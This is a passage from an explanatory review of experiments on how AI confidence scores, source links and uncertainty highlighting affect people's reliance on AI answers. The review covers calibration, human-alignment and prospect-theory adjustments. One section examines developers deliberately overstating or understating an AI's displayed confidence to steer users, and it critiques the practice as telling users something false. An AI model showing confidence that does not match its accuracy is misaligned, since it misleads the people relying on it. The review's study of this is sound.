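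But many people don't open the sources they are given. In the 2024 experiment on hedging, participants clicked a link for only 31% to 35% of the AI's answers, depending on the group, although they said they had used the links for 64% to 72%. Some apparently read only the titles, and one participant assumed the AI was right whenever a link's title contained the same answer. A list of links may therefore reassure people who never open them.

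An AI answer with links can also replace a search that people would otherwise have made. Participants without AI answers searched the internet themselves for 93% of questions, compared with 19% among those who saw unhedged answers. The AI's links may have supported its mistakes, whereas a fresh search might have turned up something that contradicted them. But some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants became suspicious when a link was broken or irrelevant.

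Lower trust doesn't guarantee more checking either. *PaperTrail* (2026), another study that showed people the sources behind AI output, found that their trust fell but their reliance did not. People would have seemed more careful if the study had used only a questionnaire.

### Is finer detail always better?

The case for finer detail is strongest when an answer is long and the reader can use parts of it. Unlike a single low score, a mark on the dose shows the reader which claim to check. The U-Lens participants wasted far fewer checks for this reason. Detail had little chance to help in Villavicencio and colleagues' study because participants had to answer each question yes or no, and knowing which word is doubtful is of limited use to someone who only needs to know whether "yes" is right.

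More detail is not always better. Shading words made people agree with more wrong answers, and scoring each step made them check less. Putting numbers on single terms made text harder to check than leaving it unmarked. Highlighting false passages worked less well than removing them, and in Ki and colleagues' translation experiment, highlighting likely errors led to fewer right decisions than any other kind of help.

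Marking single words is often the wrong way to show uncertainty. Before building U-Lens, Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed uncertain in long AI answers. People highlighted both single words and whole passages, and sometimes doubted whether two statements were consistent. One noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 but later gave 1968 as the date of its first detection. Shading either date wouldn't explain the problem, because each could look plausible alone.

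The basis for a mark seems to matter more than its size. Two sets of marks on the same kind of code had different effects because one was based on predicted edits and the other on how predictable the tokens were. Readers also need to be able to act on a mark. In the ibuprofen answer, they can look up the claim that gives the dose, but they can't look up a shaded "may". Marking claims is therefore probably better than marking words for this kind of answer.

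None of these experiments tested that directly. A fair test would give one group a single score for a long answer and another group a score for each claim, base both on the same estimates, and count the right and wrong claims each group accepted.

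## Whether a well-calibrated score is enough

People who go by a well-calibrated score should, it seems, trust each answer about as much as it deserves. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing this. In the study, 94 people guessed strangers' incomes, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and then saw a model's predictions. Fifty of the participants also saw the model's confidence scores. Ten of the 20 predictions had scores averaging 60%, and six of those were right. The other ten averaged 90%, and nine were right.

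People who saw these well-calibrated scores accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who saw none (less over-reliance), but they also rejected more correct ones (more under-reliance). The two groups' final accuracy was not significantly different.

### A calibrated score is an average

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, and 60% of the answers it scores at 60% are right. The user recognises half of these cases, and the AI is right on 90% of those and 30% of the rest. The score is perfectly calibrated across all these cases, but it is too low for the ones the user recognises and too high for the others.

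A user who accepts all these answers is right 60% of the time. A user who accepts them on familiar cases and reverses them on unfamiliar ones is right 80% of the time, because an answer with a 30% chance of being right has a 70% chance once reversed. A user who rejects any answer scored below 65% rejects even the familiar-case answers, which are right 90% of the time. Following the score alone can therefore lead to over-trust or distrust.

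The person with the sore knee may be in a similar position. Suppose the assistant's 85% is accurate on average across everyone who asks about ibuprofen and blood thinners. If this person also has liver disease and didn't mention it, the usual daily dose of paracetamol may be too high for them, so the answer is less than 85% likely to be right.

Users can often do better by combining the score with what they know, but they may still not make the best decisions, even when the score is perfectly calibrated. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that higher confidence, whether the AI's or the user's own, never makes a rational user less willing to accept an answer. They prove that in some situations with perfectly calibrated scores, no such user can make the best decisions, even though the user's own confidence is a sensible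 guide on average.

The table adds a second score to the example and gives the share of answers that are right for each combination of scores. All four combinations are equally common.

| AI's score | User recognises the case | User doesn't recognise it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 70% | 45% | 95% | 70% |

The AI is right slightly more often on cases the user recognises (67.5%) than on other cases (62.5%), so recognising a case can reasonably make the user more confident in the answer. The best rule is right 77.5% of the time, but it requires accepting familiar answers scored at 60% and reversing familiar answers scored at 70%, which hardly anyone would think to do. For a user who never trusts an answer less because its score is higher, the best rule is to reverse only the unfamiliar answers scored at 60%. That rule is right 75% of the time.

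Popular misconceptions could produce this pattern. The user has heard the false claim before and the model's training data repeated it many times, so the user is confident in it and the model gives it a high confidence score.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's remedy is a condition they call human-alignment. Let h be the user's confidence that a statement is true before seeing the score, and b the AI's confidence. The scores are perfectly aligned if

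P(true | h, b) ≤ P(true | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

The condition is that if both the user and the AI are at least as confident about one group of statements as about another, the first group must be true at least as often. The figures in the table don't meet this condition, because familiar answers are right 90% of the time when the score is 60% but only 45% of the time when it is 70%. When the condition holds, a rational user could follow at least one of the best possible rules.

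A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of what researchers call multicalibration. In the example, the four groups of answers would then have scores of 90%, 30%, 45% and 95%. But users would have to state their confidence before seeing a score, and two people could see different scores for the same answer. The developer would also need enough checked answers at every level of user confidence.

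### Does alignment help people?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked at 15,063 recorded judgements by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, naming cities in photos and guessing incomes. People with AI help did better than the AI alone only on the city photos, where the scores were best aligned. But four tasks is a very small sample, and the better-aligned scores also tended to be better calibrated, so either property could explain the result.

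Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez separated the two in a later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). They recruited 703 people for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess.

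The AI's confidence was calibrated by design. For each score, half the piles contained somewhat more red cards than the score implied, and half contained fewer by the same amount. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the worst-aligned group, they showed too few red cards when the pile had more than the score implied, and too many when it had fewer, so players' own impressions tended to mislead them.

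When their first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the worst-aligned group. Better calibration can't explain this, because the worst-aligned group's scores had the lowest measured calibration error (0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090). But the groups saw different selections of cards, which may account for some of the gap. In some games, players in the better-aligned groups also gave up good guesses after seeing the AI's score.

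A fourth group is a fairer test of what a developer could do. These players saw cards biased like the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had used data from 302 other players to recalibrate the scores for four levels of player confidence. This reduced the largest violation of the alignment condition from 0.20 to 0.12. Players made the best final guess only about two percentage points more often, and the evidence of improvement was weak for those whose first guess was poor.

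Alignment might help more over time by making a good rule easier to learn. Without it, users with four levels of confidence in themselves and ten possible AI scores would have to learn what to do in each of 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, they need only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyzes the total extra loss from learning by trial and error instead of using the best rule from the start. Over T decisions, with H levels of user confidence and B possible scores, this loss grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T) in the worst case. With perfect alignment, an algorithm can limit it to the order of √(H × T × log T), regardless of the number of possible scores.

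They tested this on recorded data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed a higher score was a better sign learned faster in every case except income guessing, where the assumption was too far from the truth. But these algorithms received the outcome of every decision, while people have worse memories and rarely get such complete feedback.

### How large a probability feels

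A score can be accurate for a particular user and still affect their decision too much or too little. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A standard formula for the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where p is the stated probability and γ controls the distortion. There is none when γ is 1.

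*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* used a γ of 0.71, which an earlier survey had estimated for Americans. With this value, a stated 90% has a weight of 0.79 and a stated 10% a weight of 0.17. The researchers treated these weights as the probabilities people perceive and adjusted the displayed scores to compensate. An exact correction would display a true 80% as about 91% and a true 10% as about 5%.

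They tested this in two experiments, each with 20 cases per person. In one, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Different groups saw raw scores, calibrated scores, or one of these two with the prospect-theory adjustment. Another group saw adjusted scores paired with random outcomes.

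Calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed the scores. It had little to correct because the raw scores were off by an average of only 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans. In both experiments, decisions correlated significantly more with scores that were both calibrated and adjusted than with scores that were only calibrated. As in the city-photo experiment with inflated and deflated scores, reported trust did not differ significantly between any of the groups shown informative scores.

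The researchers measured how closely decisions followed the scores, not whether the decisions were better, though they describe this as an improvement in decision-making. Someone planning a wedding might sensibly move it indoors at a 30% chance of rain and gain nothing from reacting more strongly to 90%. The adjustment also spreads scores towards 0% and 100%, which can raise a correlation by itself because random variation in people's ratings then matters less. The group with random outcomes doesn't rule this out, since those people could learn that their scores were useless.

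The adjustment may also correct the wrong distortion. The formula gives a stated 85% a weight of 0.73, but Li and Steyvers estimate that beginners read an AI's 85% as about 86%. If their estimate is more accurate for AI scores, raising high scores would cause over-trust. A decision weight describes how people choose between gambles, which may differ from how likely they think an answer is to be correct.

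### People also misjudge themselves

To choose well between their own answer and an AI's, people need to know how likely each is to be right, and a confidence score covers only the AI's. Suppose an AI's answer has an accurate score of 80%. Someone who feels 90% sure of a different answer, but is right only 60% of the time when they feel that way, will keep their own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right. Someone who feels 60% sure but is right 90% of the time will make the opposite mistake and switch to the AI's. Calibrating the AI further won't prevent either mistake, because its score is already accurate.

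In Ma and colleagues' first study, people made more final errors when their confidence in their first guess didn't match whether it was right. The researchers then tested three ways to improve people's confidence judgements, in a second study with 241 people and no AI:

- explaining why their guess might be wrong
- betting on their guess
- practising on 20 cases, with feedback on whether they had been too confident or not confident enough

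Explaining and feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but people found explaining more mentally demanding. Betting had no significant effect. People who got no help were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the explaining and feedback groups did, so the users who most need help may not ask for it.

In the third study, 57 people went through the feedback session and 60 didn't. All of them then worked with an AI that showed its confidence. Feedback reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. The group that received it had higher final accuracy than the other group and than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

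This is weaker evidence for calibrating self-confidence than it seems, because the feedback session also gave people extra practice at guessing incomes. Those who had it were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction, and their accuracy did not rise significantly afterward. Under-reliance here meant a wrong final answer when the AI was right, so better first guesses would reduce it even if people used the AI in the same way. When the person and the AI initially disagreed, feedback did not significantly improve final accuracy.

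People who got feedback were also more likely to follow whichever side was more confident. This helped when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but they made more errors than the other group when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Perfect calibration doesn't remove such cases, since one in ten answers scored at 90% is still wrong.

### Should developers shift scores on purpose?

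If people misread accurate scores, a developer could show inaccurate ones that lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using the same four tasks about paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes. People marked their answer and confidence on a scale between two options, saw where the AI's answer fell on that scale, and could then move their mark. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers.

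The researchers used data from 246 people to model how likely someone was to move their mark and how far. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that the model predicted would most improve people's final answers. The change they found overstated confidence, with a jump at the bottom of the scale that made even barely confident advice look fairly confident.

In tests with new participants, the overstated scores improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Compared with unmodified scores, they raised British participants' final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant for the British and American participants combined.

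These results seem to conflict with the city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues, in which inflated scores reduced the benefit of AI help. The likely reason is that the AI was better than people by a wider margin in Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks. There, people alone were right 64% to 73% of the time and the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more would help. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 70%.

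Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 40 two-choice questions, and the AI is right on 30 of them. If overstated scores make the person switch to the AI's answer in 70% of disagreements instead of 50%, regardless of who is right, the person gains six right answers and loses two. If the AI is right on only 15 of the 40, the person gains three and loses five. Overstating confidence reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so it improves accuracy only if the AI is right in most of the disagreements.

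Understating confidence can have a different benefit. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original scores, which understated its accuracy, another saw well-calibrated scores, and a third saw only its yes-or-no predictions.

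Only the group with the cautious scores became better calibrated. Its calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group. People who saw the cautious scores had apparently become more cautious in general, which suited their accuracy of about 70%, without learning which cells were hard to judge.

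The best argument for shifting a score is that people can misread an accurate one. If they act on "80%" as though the chance were 70%, a higher number might convey the true chance better. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare the shift to a nudge that helps people take in what the score means.

But a user who sees 91% for answers that are right 80% of the time has been told something false. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead people and say their method is not currently suitable for practical use. Someone who takes the number literally, or passes it on to a doctor, would be worse off. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* also rejects secret misreporting. It proposes keeping the calibrated probability available and openly labelling any altered score used for teaching.

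The effect of a hidden shift may not last either. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions, so participants had little chance to notice that the scores were inflated. Li and Steyvers gave participants feedback on every answer, and they learned to discount overconfident scores within 50 answers. Users who learn to do this would cancel out the shift, but the rest would still be misled. If a developer then inflated the scores further, users would have to adjust again.

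The right shift also depends on the task and the aim. Overstating confidence helped people use accurate advice, understating it helped them learn to judge alone, and Warren and colleagues recommend low scores to protect trust after errors. A chat assistant might answer a programming question better than the user could, then answer a question about the user's own family worse than the user could. No fixed shift would suit both questions, so for a general assistant the case against hidden shifts is much stronger than the case for them.

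### What a single score needs

An assistant that shows a single confidence score should first state what the score refers to, as in the card game. None of the experiments with AI answers tested whether a line explaining the score changes which answers people accept or reject.

Developers should also test calibration on the task at hand, using the exact score that users will see. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that three confidence signals for the same 554 moves by GPT-4.1 in a collaborative puzzle differed in how well they tracked whether a move was right. Tests of how calibration affects people have had mixed results. Calibrated scores beat miscalibrated ones in the city-photo experiment, but in Ma and colleagues' first study they brought no significant gain over showing no scores. Testing calibration separately for confident and unconfident users would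 catch problems that don't show up in an overall average. So far, scores recalibrated in this way have been tested on people only in the card game, and the benefit was small.

Finally, users need feedback on the AI's scores and their own judgement. Li and Steyvers showed that people can learn what an AI's scores mean, and Ma and colleagues showed that people can learn to judge their own confidence better, but both studies used short tasks with known answers. An assistant could let users record which answers they had checked, then show them how often answers with similar scores were right and how often they had wrongly accepted or rejected an answer. Nobody has tested this for long answers like the one about ibuprofen.
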